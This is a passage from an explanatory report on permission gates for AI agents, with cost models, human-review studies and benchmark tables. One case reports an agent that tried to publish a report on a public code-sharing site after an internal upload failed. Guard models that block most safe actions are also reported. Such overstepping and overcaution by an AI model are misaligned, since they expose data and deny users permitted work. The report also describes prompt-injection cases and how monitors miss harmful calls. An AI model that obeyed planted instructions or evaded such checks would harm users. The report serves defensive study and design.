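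| Ask a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions | $6.89 |

The attentive reviewer saves about two thirds of the cost of allowing everything. The inattentive one is slightly worse than no reviewer at all. Asking beats allowing only if

`phL > c + (1 − p)rB`

which means that the harm the reviewer prevents has to exceed the cost of the reviewer's time and mistakes. Here, that requires a catch rate above 14.5%.

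A reviewer's attention also affects when asking is the right choice. If the reviewer catches 80%, asking is the cheapest option when p is between about 0.2% and 6.3%, but that range shrinks to between about 1.06% and 1.54% if the reviewer catches 13.6%. Hardly any company can estimate p precisely enough to use the second range, so a company with the less attentive reviewer may as well choose between allowing and refusing.

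The formula has three limitations. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $2 million also has an expected cost of $20, but a small shop might not survive that loss. If L covers only the company's own losses, the formula leaves out the effect of a wrong decision on a loan applicant. It also treats h as fixed, although each extra request may make the reviewer less careful with the next one.

### How closely people look

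Anthropic compared human approval with auto mode, its classifier for coding agents. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

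Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have helped very little. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the classifier and a reviewer together would have caught 89.6%.

People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the cost example, this would raise the cost of asking from $19.49 to $21.89 per action, so a check that was barely worthwhile early in the session would later cost more than it saved.

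These figures warrant caution. Anthropic sells the classifier and published the comparison when it made auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. Each saw a single planted command, so the study is weak evidence of how well a manager would judge a $900 refund. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepted that the classifier is better than constant prompting, but he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection.

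In Anthropic's usage data, people approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent. That rate doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were harmful. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. They probably reject many of these because they want the task done another way, not because they think the plan is dangerous, but the rejections still show that people engage with a plan in a way they rarely do with a single command.

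Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

#### Independent studies

People did better in two independent experiments, though still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of those 7. They approved 88% of the unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% of the public posts about the user's trip, so they were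 evidently reading the requests. Some of the approvals weren't mistakes, since people can welcome a call they didn't request.

Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When those rules prompted them about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time, though they saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Still, fewer prompts evidently don't guarantee closer attention, at least in a session this short. It is also tempting to choose "ask" to put off a decision that a fixed rule such as R3 could settle.

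In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged 12 requests each. With an ordinary prompt, they stopped 45% of the harmful requests, about three times the rate in Anthropic's study. But they had no other work to do and half the requests were harmful, so a manager who sees one bad refund a month will probably be less alert.

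Indirect evidence from people's actual work fits this picture. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than others, so warnings alone may not help much.

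*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from each person's earliest reviews to their latest. Approvals of code written by people fell over roughly the same months, which suggests that the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. The agents may have improved, though, and the study didn't measure code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but no decline in the language of their reviews.

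Reviewers can also miss defects when they put effort into checking. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others.

### Whether explanations help the reviewer

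An explanation can make an inattentive reviewer's decisions worse. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations can increase overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. In the same year, Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces that push people to think before they accept advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that such measures reduced overreliance but often made the software less pleasant to use. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. On this account, an explanation helps only if it makes checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

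Newer experiments mostly support that view. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but didn't make people better at spotting errors. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, which is not a reliable difference.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that when people with no experience of AI first answered correctly and the AI system suggested a wrong answer, 73.3% switched to the wrong answer after reading a text explanation. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that rejecting correct advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice, and that explanations don't always prevent it.

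These experiments concerned advice, not an agent's actions. Hossain and colleagues came closer to the gate's problem. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. Misled by a planted instruction, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless. Each participant saw one of four versions of the approval screen:

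| What the reviewer sees | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the events behind this statement. It leaves the judgment to the reviewer. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from rearranging them could be due to chance, and it disappeared when the problem ran through several intermediate steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either layout.

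With the invented costs used earlier, replacing the short description with the consequence view would lower the cost of asking from about $15.50 to $11.00. If the longer reading time doubles c, the saving shrinks by $2. Wrongful rejections account for $4.20 of the $11.00, nearly as much as the harm that still gets through. A retailer that counts only the harm prevented would therefore overrate the new screen.

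At the refund desk, the manager's screen might read, "This refund brings the total on the order to $360, and the only evidence of damage is a photo." Even a good display can create false confidence. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in which an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also made them more confident when they were wrong.

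### Designing the approval

The manager has other work to do, so the gate should send few approval requests and make each one worth reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect, such as `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever the script contains.

Asking a person to approve a whole plan at once reduces the number of requests. Suppose a customer returns five items from one order, and the agent proposes five refunds of $180 each. R5 would send each refund after the first to a manager separately. A single request listing all five takes less time and makes the $900 total easy to see.

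For longer tasks, checks along the way may work better than one check at the end. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents and saw them confirm a result, look for the error, correct it, and redo the later steps. They built a model that places checks to minimise the expected time for this cycle. In a test with 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The model minimises time, not harm, so it doesn't replace a check before an irreversible step.

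Approving a plan shouldn't authorize every action the agent then takes. Hossain and colleagues bind each approval to the exact action the reviewer saw. The tool, item and recipient come from the monitor's own record, not the agent's description. If the arguments change after approval, the system checks again. They cite Yang Wang's *Approval Laundering* (2026), which studies coding tools that can execute something other than what the user approved.

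At the refund desk, paying a refund would also use up its approval. An approved plan with five refunds would contain five approvals, each good for one payment. If a payment times out, the gate should check the payment system to see whether the money went out before it allows a retry. It also has to reread the other records then, as it did for the $900 table.

The manager needs more options than yes and no. Khan and colleagues also let the reviewer modify an action. If the manager cuts the $900 refund to $600, the customer has to confirm again under R2, because they agreed to a different amount. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting an approach. For example, a manager who thinks the photo is fake doesn't want the agent to request $880 instead. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the manager may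 just be tired.

None of this helps if the manager can't judge the case or sees it too late. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore calls for an independent basis for the reviewer's judgment and a checkpoint that stops the action. The retailer can use Anthropic's method to test whether its managers reject bad requests, by occasionally planting a refund request that nobody should approve, with the payment disconnected. The results would give the retailer its own figure for h. Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest two cheaper measures, rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person.

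Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This conflicts less with its test results than it seems to, because carefully reviewing one important change is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of the day.

### Whether refusing is the safer error

Many designers would rather block too much than too little. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, deliberately overestimate hidden risk and accept that this will wrongly block some actions. Their automatic controller can tighten the gate's thresholds or stop the agent, but it can never loosen the thresholds, because they argue that an attacker could otherwise trick it into doing so. They have not yet tested the design empirically.

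The usual argument for this preference is that a refusal can be undone, and for small refunds that argument is sound. If the gate wrongly blocks the $64 kettle refund, the retailer can still pay it tomorrow, but if the gate lets the $64 go to a thief, the money is probably gone.

But someone has to notice the mistake first. A wrong payment appears in the accounts, while only the customer can see that a refund never happened, and many customers will give up. Marín and Chaudhary describe how strictness can reinforce itself. The system has little data on some group of people and sets stricter thresholds for them. This leads to more blocks, which the system records as anomalies, and the anomalies seem to justify the thresholds. A person has to break this loop if the controller can only tighten thresholds.

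An agent can also respond to a refusal or failure by trying something worse. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the second attempt.

The argument fails altogether when refusing does lasting harm. Suppose an agent pays a household's bills, and an insurance premium is due at midnight. If the payment doesn't go out, the cover lapses and the household's expected loss, B, is $5,000 instead of $30. With the other numbers as before, allowing the payment costs $20 and refusing it costs $4,950. Asking the attentive reviewer costs $154.50, because there is a 3% chance that they reject a legitimate payment. Asking would beat allowing only if the reviewer rejected fewer than 3 in 1,000 legitimate payments and always answered before midnight.

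Fraudsters often invent deadlines, such as "pay tonight or lose your cover", so p is much higher than 1% if the deadline comes only from an email. The gate should therefore take the due date from the insurer's account or an earlier contract, not from the message demanding payment.

Medical cases can be harder because wrongly allowing an action and wrongly blocking it can both cause irreversible harm. Suppose a hospital agent proposes an antibiotic for a patient with suspected sepsis, and the gate can't reach the allergy records. A rule like R7 would block the order, and the patient could die without the antibiotic. But allowing the order could cause a fatal allergic reaction. The only sensible choice is to ask a clinician immediately and explain that the allergy records are unavailable, which works only if the hospital has arranged for someone to answer.

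Every held action therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody responds. The $900 refund can wait until Monday. For the insurance premium, the agent should ask a second person on call and, if that person doesn't answer either, follow a rule the household set in advance, such as paying up to a fixed amount to an insurer it has paid before.

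## Measuring how much legitimate work a gate blocks

The number of refunds the retailer's gate blocks each day is a poor measure of whether the gate is too strict. It includes correct blocks as well as wrongful ones, and it makes no distinction between a customer who is delayed ten seconds and one who loses the refund. Transparency, the requirement that a gate leave compliant runs unchanged, doesn't help much either, because a gate fails it after one wrongful block, however many follow. Researchers therefore use several measures, and a gate can do well on one and badly on another.

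### Four measures

- **Wrongful-block rate:** the share of permitted calls that the gate refuses.
- **Needless-escalation rate:** the share of permitted calls that the gate holds for a person although the policy lets the agent make them alone.
- **Interrupted tasks:** the share of legitimate tasks with at least one wrongful block or needless escalation.
- **Benign utility:** the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. It has to be compared with the figure for the same agent without the gate.

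In an invented example, the refund agent handles 1,000 legitimate requests in a day and makes 4,000 permitted calls. The gate wrongly blocks 60 of these calls and needlessly sends another 100 to a manager. The affected calls occur in 120 conversations. Usually the agent corrects its call or the manager approves it, but ten customers leave without a refund they would have received if there were no gate.

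| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrongful-block rate | 1.5% (60 of 4,000 calls) |
| Needless-escalation rate | 2.5% (100 of 4,000 calls) |
| Interrupted tasks | 12% (120 of 1,000 requests) |
| Benign utility | 91%, compared with 92% without the gate |

Benign utility doesn't count the 100 pointless approvals the manager handled, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that this gate lowers it by one percentage point. It also ignores delay, so a $64 refund that a customer waits two days for counts as a success.

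The measures also differ in what counts as an error. A block is wrongful if the policy allowed the action, while benign utility depends on whether the user got what they asked for. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, which is the only place the account number appears. The policy that Yu and colleagues wrote for these tasks allows payments only to recipients the user has identified or has dealt with before, so the NOMOS gate blocks the payment. Arguably the block isn't wrongful, because the gate applied the policy correctly, but the bill is still unpaid. If a retailer finds low benign utility and hardly any wrongful blocks, it should look for the fault in its policy.

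### Why a low rate per call can mislead

If a gate wrongly blocks a share f of permitted calls, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a task of n calls is

`1 − (1 − f)^n`

Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of real calls, and its first stage alone blocked 8.5%. The table shows what these rates would mean for tasks of different lengths.

| Calls in the task | Chance of a wrongful block at 0.4% | Chance at 8.5% |
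|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 36% |
| 20 | 8% | 83% |
| 200 | 55% | Nearly 100% |

A refund takes perhaps five calls, so a gate that blocks 0.4% of legitimate calls would interrupt one refund in 50. A coding agent that works on a task for several hours can easily make 200 calls, and the same gate would interrupt more than half of such tasks.

Errors tend to cluster, so the formula overestimates the share of tasks affected. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) ran recorded AgentDojo tasks through a strict gate. In one version of the test, the gate flagged 26.5% of legitimate calls, and tasks averaged about 3.6 calls each. If every task had been that long and the flags had fallen at random, about 67% of tasks would have contained at least one, but only 41% did. Clustering means the gate interrupts fewer people, but it may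 interrupt them constantly because something about their work looks suspicious.

How much a wrongful block disrupts work depends on what happens next. Under auto mode, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. Anthropic says the software goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If 0.4% of legitimate calls are wrongly blocked, an agent would need to make about 5,000 of them to reach twenty wrongful blocks. Three in a row is more likely than it would be if errors were independent, because a classifier that wrongly blocks one call will probably block a similar one.

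#### Most blocks can be wrong

Because harmful calls are rare, most of a gate's blocks can be wrong even if it blocks only a small share of legitimate calls. Auto mode missed 17% of overreaching actions in Anthropic's test. At that rate, if 100 of 100,000 calls were harmful, it would stop 83 of them. It would also block 0.4% of the 99,900 legitimate calls, or about 400, so only 83 of its 483 blocks (about 17%) would be right. If one call in 100 were harmful, 68% of the blocks would be right.

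The gate may still be worth having. If we reuse the figures from the earlier comparison of asking with refusing, $2,000 for each harmful call and $30 for each wrongly blocked one, the gate prevents $166,000 of harm at a cost of $12,000. But most of the blocks people deal with will be mistakes, and they may conclude that the gate is broken.

This gets worse as agents improve. In Shavit's live test of a newer agent running GPT-5.2, the agent followed none of 20 planted instructions. When an agent proposes fewer harmful calls, the gate has fewer to block, but it still blocks legitimate calls as often as before.

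Raw counts of blocks are therefore hard to interpret. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of coding sessions include at least one auto mode block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate work. To support either claim, someone would have to sort the blocks into correct and wrongful ones. Most companies could do this because they have few blocks. If a gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of legitimate calls, a refund desk with 5,000 legitimate refunds a day and five calls per refund would have about 100 wrongful blocks a day to find.

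### Gates that cost a lot

Yu and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with the same 26-billion-parameter model acting as the agent throughout. They tested each defence in 48 attempts without an attack and 288 with one. Progent ran in its automatic form, in which a model writes a new policy for each task from the user's request.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Benign utility |
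|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Repeating the user's request to the agent | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Letting a model choose the tools in advance | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

NOMOS seems to lower benign utility by about eight points and Progent by about 17, but the sample is small. The gap between NOMOS and no gate is four attempts out of 48. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1, so it could be chance, as could the difference between the two gates. Progent's loss is probably real, with an interval from 4.2 to 31.2 points. A test would need roughly 400 separate tasks with each defence to reliably detect a fall from 79% to 71%.

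The refusal log is more informative here than the percentages. NOMOS refused three calls in its 48 attempts without an attack. Two were payments of the bill in the file, and the third was a refund the agent was about to send to the user's own account by mistake. The rest of the gap came from attempts where the gate refused nothing, so blocking can't have caused it.

The comparison may also be unfair to Progent, since Yu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system and used a small model to write its policies. Progent's developers reported a loss of only three points across AgentDojo, from 79.4% to 76.3%.

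There is much less doubt about AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in which the agent works in a company's chat. The agent completed 90.5% of the 21 tasks without a gate and 57.1% with an early form of NOMOS's rules. After Yu and colleagues repaired the broken rule that had let attacks through, it completed 14.3%, about nine fewer tasks than before the repair. On tasks with email, files and calendars, utility fell from 87.5% to 65.0%.

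#### A gate that plans each task

Shavit's gate has a model write a plan before the agent reads anything. The plan lists the tools the user's request should need, the limits on their arguments, and sometimes the order of the calls. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan. It sends a call with an unexpected argument to review, and blocks one that uses an unlisted tool or comes too early. The table gives results for 76 tasks, where "flagged" covers both reviews and blocks.

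| What the gate checks | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate calls flagged | Legitimate tasks flagged | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tools | 10.2% | 10.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 17.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| The full plan, including order | 3.3% | 25.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The simplest check gives most of the protection. Checking arguments sends about one more task in six to needless review but blocks no more tasks. Adding the remaining checks lowers the attack success rate by another 2.2 percentage points and nearly doubles the share of legitimate tasks blocked. About a third of legitimate tasks still contained a flagged call after a second model reconsidered the flags.

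These are replays of recordings from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the agent could not react to a block. In live use it might find another way to finish the task or carry out the attack. The replays therefore probably overstate both how much legitimate work the gate blocks and how well it protects against attacks.

AgentDojo's own tool filter, like the tools-only check, restricts the agent to tools that a model chose in advance. In live runs on the same 76 tasks, the older agent completed 69.7% of them with the filter and 67.1% without it. But in the banking test by Yu and colleagues, this kind of filter lowered task completion by 21 points. The amount of legitimate work a gate blocks also depends on the agent and the tasks, so a buyer can't look up a single figure for it.

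### Gates that cost little or nothing

Hong and colleagues found no loss when they added fixed rules to the tools in three benchmarks. The table shows the share of tasks completed on the first attempt.

| Tasks | Agent | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline tasks | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| 50 airline tasks | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| 100 in-car assistant tasks | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
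| 300 medical records tasks | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

Only the gains on the in-car and medical tasks are statistically significant, but the medical gain depends on which agents are used for comparison. Agents that wrote their own web requests, with no purpose-built tools and no rules, completed 64% of the medical tasks, which is not significantly different from 67%. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might detect only large effects, so a small loss on some kinds of task remains possible.

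According to an examination of the agents' records, a block keeps the agent from finishing with the wrong result. The error message identifies the requirement the call violated, so the agent can correct the call and carry on.

NOMOS had a similar effect on airline tasks. With its rules in place, a second agent running Llama 3.3 70B completed 46.8% of tasks, up from 22.8%, but it made only 28 changes, compared with 413 without the gate.

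The benchmark can reward that kind of inactivity. *PolicyGuard* counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should refuse the customer's request. A gate that blocked every change could therefore score up to 48%, slightly more than either agent that Yu and colleagues tested behind NOMOS. This makes a rise in the overall airline score weak evidence that a gate lets legitimate work through, and the score on tasks that require a change would be better evidence. The medical result is also more convincing, since none of those 300 tasks gives the agent a reason to break the policy.

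### Why the results differ

A gate raises benign utility when it blocks a mistake that would have ruined the task, and lowers it when it blocks a call the task needed. Let u be the share of tasks the agent completes without the gate. If the gate ruins a share a of those successes and rescues a share b of the failures, benign utility changes by

`b(1 − u) − au`

Suppose a gate ruins 5% of successes and rescues 20% of failures. An agent that completes 40% of its tasks gains 10 percentage points. One that completes 90% loses 2.5, because it has few failures left to rescue. The break-even point is 80%. The airline results fit this pattern, with larger gains for the weaker model in both studies, although GPT-4o's gain could be due to chance. A company that replaces its agent with a better one should measure the gate's effect on task completion again.

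#### Targets that the agent finds by reading

The share of successes that a gate ruins depends heavily on where the agent gets its targets, such as an account to pay or a person to write to. Many of the airline and medical rules check a call against the company's own records, such as whether the passenger has already flown, so when one of them blocks a call, the agent has probably made a mistake.

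NOMOS's rules for Slack instead require the user to have named the target. A typical legitimate task is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The user never gives the article's address, so the agent gets it from the chat. An attacker's instruction to open a web page also appears in the chat, and the rule can't distinguish the two addresses. Yu and colleagues conclude that no tuning of this rule can stop it from blocking legitimate tasks. A policy could accept targets from another source, such as the company's own directory, but they haven't tested whether attackers could exploit that.

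R3 blocks little legitimate work at the refund desk because it takes the card from the payment record, so the agent never has to find the card in a message. If the same retailer built an agent to pay suppliers, that agent would read account numbers from invoices. A rule that allowed only accounts an employee had named would block much of its work.

#### Gaps in the gate's knowledge

Shavit's gate mostly failed because the model couldn't predict how a task would go. About 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. In a separate set of 21 development tasks, 26 of the 35 flagged calls were flagged only because they came earlier than the plan allowed. Many flagged calls could do little harm by themselves. Of the 73 flagged calls in the main test, 32 only looked up the user's own data and 12 opened a web page.

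Crude conditions also cause some wrongful blocks. In a travel task, NOMOS blocked the agent from creating a calendar event because the user had asked the agent to "add" it, and "add" wasn't among the verbs the gate recognised as a request.

Guard models can also go wrong by treating a powerful tool as a sign of danger. A guard that has seen a payment tool only in attacks, for example, may well learn to flag every payment. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by training a guard for single actions on both attacks and ordinary tasks that used the same tools harmlessly. Adding the ordinary tasks raised the guard's F1 score on one test from 69.2 to 75.2.

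### Tests made only of attacks

A gate that refuses everything stops every attack, so it gets a perfect score on a benchmark that contains only attacks. Some published guard models come close to refusing everything. Zheng and colleagues measured how often four models judged safe and unsafe actions correctly.

| Model | Unsafe actions judged correctly | Safe actions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
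| AgentDoG | 98.8% | 26.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 96.4% | 42.3% |
| TS-Guard | 74.7% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 22.2% | 98.9% |

AgentDoG would score highest on a test that contained only attacks, but it raises a false alarm on nearly three quarters of safe actions. ShieldAgent showed the same weakness when it guarded a working agent on AgentHarm, which includes harmful and harmless tasks. It cut the agent's score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 1.3, the best result of any guard in the comparison, but it also cut the completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 18.7%.

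A test that includes some safe actions can still hide how much legitimate work a guard blocks. If half the actions in a test are unsafe, a guard that flags all of them, safe and unsafe, gets an F1 score of 67 out of 100. At a company where one action in 1,000 is harmful, the same guard would be useless because it would flag 999 safe actions for every harmful one.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tests six guardrails on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o. The robot received 300 safe instructions and 300 dangerous ones, and several kinds of attack were used to disguise the dangerous ones. The table shows some of the versions tested.

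| Guardrail | Attacks that caused harm | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 0% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, plan and image | 34.1% | 11.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, plan only | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard, plan only | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe is by far the best at preventing harm, but a robot that uses it can do almost no useful work. It has a model write safety conditions and checks every movement against them, and the conditions were far too sensitive for ordinary housework.

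For the other guardrails in the table, the completion rate is close to what multiplication predicts. For example, EMBGuard lets through 68.9% of safe instructions, and 68.9% of 64.8% is 44.6%, just below the measured 45.8%. A false alarm usually ended the task in these tests, whereas the agents that Hong and colleagues tested received a reason and could try again. This probably explains part of the gap between the two studies.

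Combining all the measures into one score can hide how many attacks a guardrail misses. Wang and colleagues rank the guardrails by the average of five measures, including speed. RoboSafe comes last, but the top-ranked guardrail, a version of Llama Guard, lets 40% of attacks through. A buyer would do better to set a limit on wrongful blocks and then compare how much harm the guardrails within that limit stop.

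### When people turn the gate off

Benchmarks also don't capture the risk that human users will disable a gate. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Others had weakened the check without switching it off. About half of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule to allow certain shell commands. In 5% of cases the rule allowed every command, and another 43% of users had allowed a whole programming language, which has much the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

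These people were avoiding prompts rather than wrongful blocks. But a prompt about a harmless command is a needless escalation, and people would probably try to avoid frequent wrongful blocks too. Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

A stricter gate can therefore prevent less harm than a looser one. Auto mode's first stage alone caught 93.4% of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's test, and the full pipeline caught 83%. If more than 11% of users switched off the stricter version and everyone kept the looser one, the looser version would stop more harm. (This assumes that harmful calls are equally common among the users who leave.)

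Although the refund agent can't switch off its gate, the retailer's staff can bypass it. A manager tired of needless approvals might issue refunds directly in the payment system, where nothing checks the card or the total. Those refunds won't appear in the gate's records, so its measured wrongful-block rate could improve. The retailer can find them by comparing the bank's list of refunds with the gate's receipts, and a growing difference would suggest that the gate is too strict.

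## Reducing wrongful blocks without weakening the contract

Staff who get tired of wrongful blocks find ways around the gate, so the retailer should deal with the blocks before that happens. It makes sense to try the several remedies that leave the rules unchanged before loosening the rule responsible, because they are easier to undo if they don't work.

### Exempting lookups and rechecking flagged calls

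Many of the legitimate calls that Shavit's plan-based gate flagged were only lookups, so Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that write or send something, and one that opens web pages. The gate then let calls to the 44 read-only tools through without checking them against the plan.

An attack often starts with a harmless lookup, such as a search of the user's email, and causes harm when the agent sends the results to someone. The table counts an attack as missed only if its first harmful step got through.

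| What the gate checks | Legitimate tasks blocked, before and after the exemption | Attacks missed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and arguments | 16.2%, then 8.8% | 4.3%, then 4.3% |
| The full plan, including order | 31.1%, then 23.2% | 2.0%, then 2.0% |

Exempting 44 tools did not increase the share of missed attacks under the full plan. Exempting the web page tool as well raised it from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can carry stolen data out. A retailer has to decide on exemptions tool by tool, since even a tool that seems only to read may send data out.

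The exemption is also safe only if reading does no harm by itself. At the refund desk, that is true only of the customer's own orders. The gate could exempt order lookups from a guard model's check, but it should still enforce R1, which requires the order to belong to the logged-in customer.

Shavit's second remedy sends only flagged calls to a more careful check. A reasoning model reads the user's request, the plan, the earlier calls and the reason for the flag. It does not read tool results, because they might contain an attacker's text. It can run small calculations, for example to test whether a recipient's name appears in the request. If the check fails for any reason, the call stays flagged.

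Without the exemption, this model released 23 of 73 flagged legitimate calls. It also released one of 238 flagged attack calls, an email search that the user's own task might have needed. With the exemption, the gate still flagged 41 legitimate calls under the full plan, and the model released 9. When the gate checked only tools and arguments, the model released 7 of 28. It released no harmful calls in either version (0 of 242 and 0 of 226), so the share of missed attacks stayed the same.

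The exemption is the more efficient of the two. It cleared 32 of the 73 flags without calling a model, while the second check cleared 23 and took a median of 3.6 seconds per call. Many of those 23 were lookups anyway.

A second check may not always be this safe. Auto mode's second stage released some harmful calls that its first stage had caught. Attacks planted in AgentDojo usually involve something the user never mentioned, which is probably easier to recognise than an agent stretching a vague instruction. Shavit's results also come from replays of an older agent's work, and no attacker tried to persuade the second model through a call's arguments.

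### Telling the agent why

Some of the harm from a block depends on what the agent does next, which depends partly on the message it receives. In *LEANGUARD*, five small and mid-sized Qwen models worked through 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. When one version of the gate denied a call, it returned a message stating only that the call hadn't run. Another version returned the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

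| Gate | Tasks completed | Difference from no gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | |
| Denials with reasons | 70.9% | Could be chance (p = 0.21) |
| Bare denials | 68.9% | Unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007) |

The gap between 70.9% and 68.9% could be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the table doesn't establish that giving reasons saved two percentage points.

The agents' behaviour gives better evidence. They repeated the same forbidden call 30% of the time after a bare denial, but 22% of the time when given reasons. With reasons, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that an agent later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1% (p = 0.02).

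Many of the denied calls should have stayed blocked, so even 9.1% is less poor than it sounds. Of 1,613 policy denials, 534 involved tools the agent wasn't allowed to use, 191 repeated an action already completed, and 153 proposed an action the policy prohibits outright.

Giving reasons for denials didn't help much in the retail tasks, where completion fell from 73.9% without the gate to 66.0% with it. One cause may be that 158 of the denied calls broke a retail rule stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and a clear message can't correct a wrong rule.

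A denial message can also include the correction. The researchers wrote a program that searches for a small change to the denied call and proves that the rules would accept the changed call. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of those, the change was to send the refund to the order's original payment method.

The agents never received these corrections, so nobody knows how much they would help. When an agent later made the same correction by itself, it completed the task in 16 of 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. (Agents that correct themselves may simply be the better ones.)

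At the refund desk, the message could be "R3: this order was paid with card 4417, so the refund must go to that card." The gate shouldn't switch cards silently, because the customer confirmed a different card and R2 requires a new confirmation.

### Letting the agent carry on

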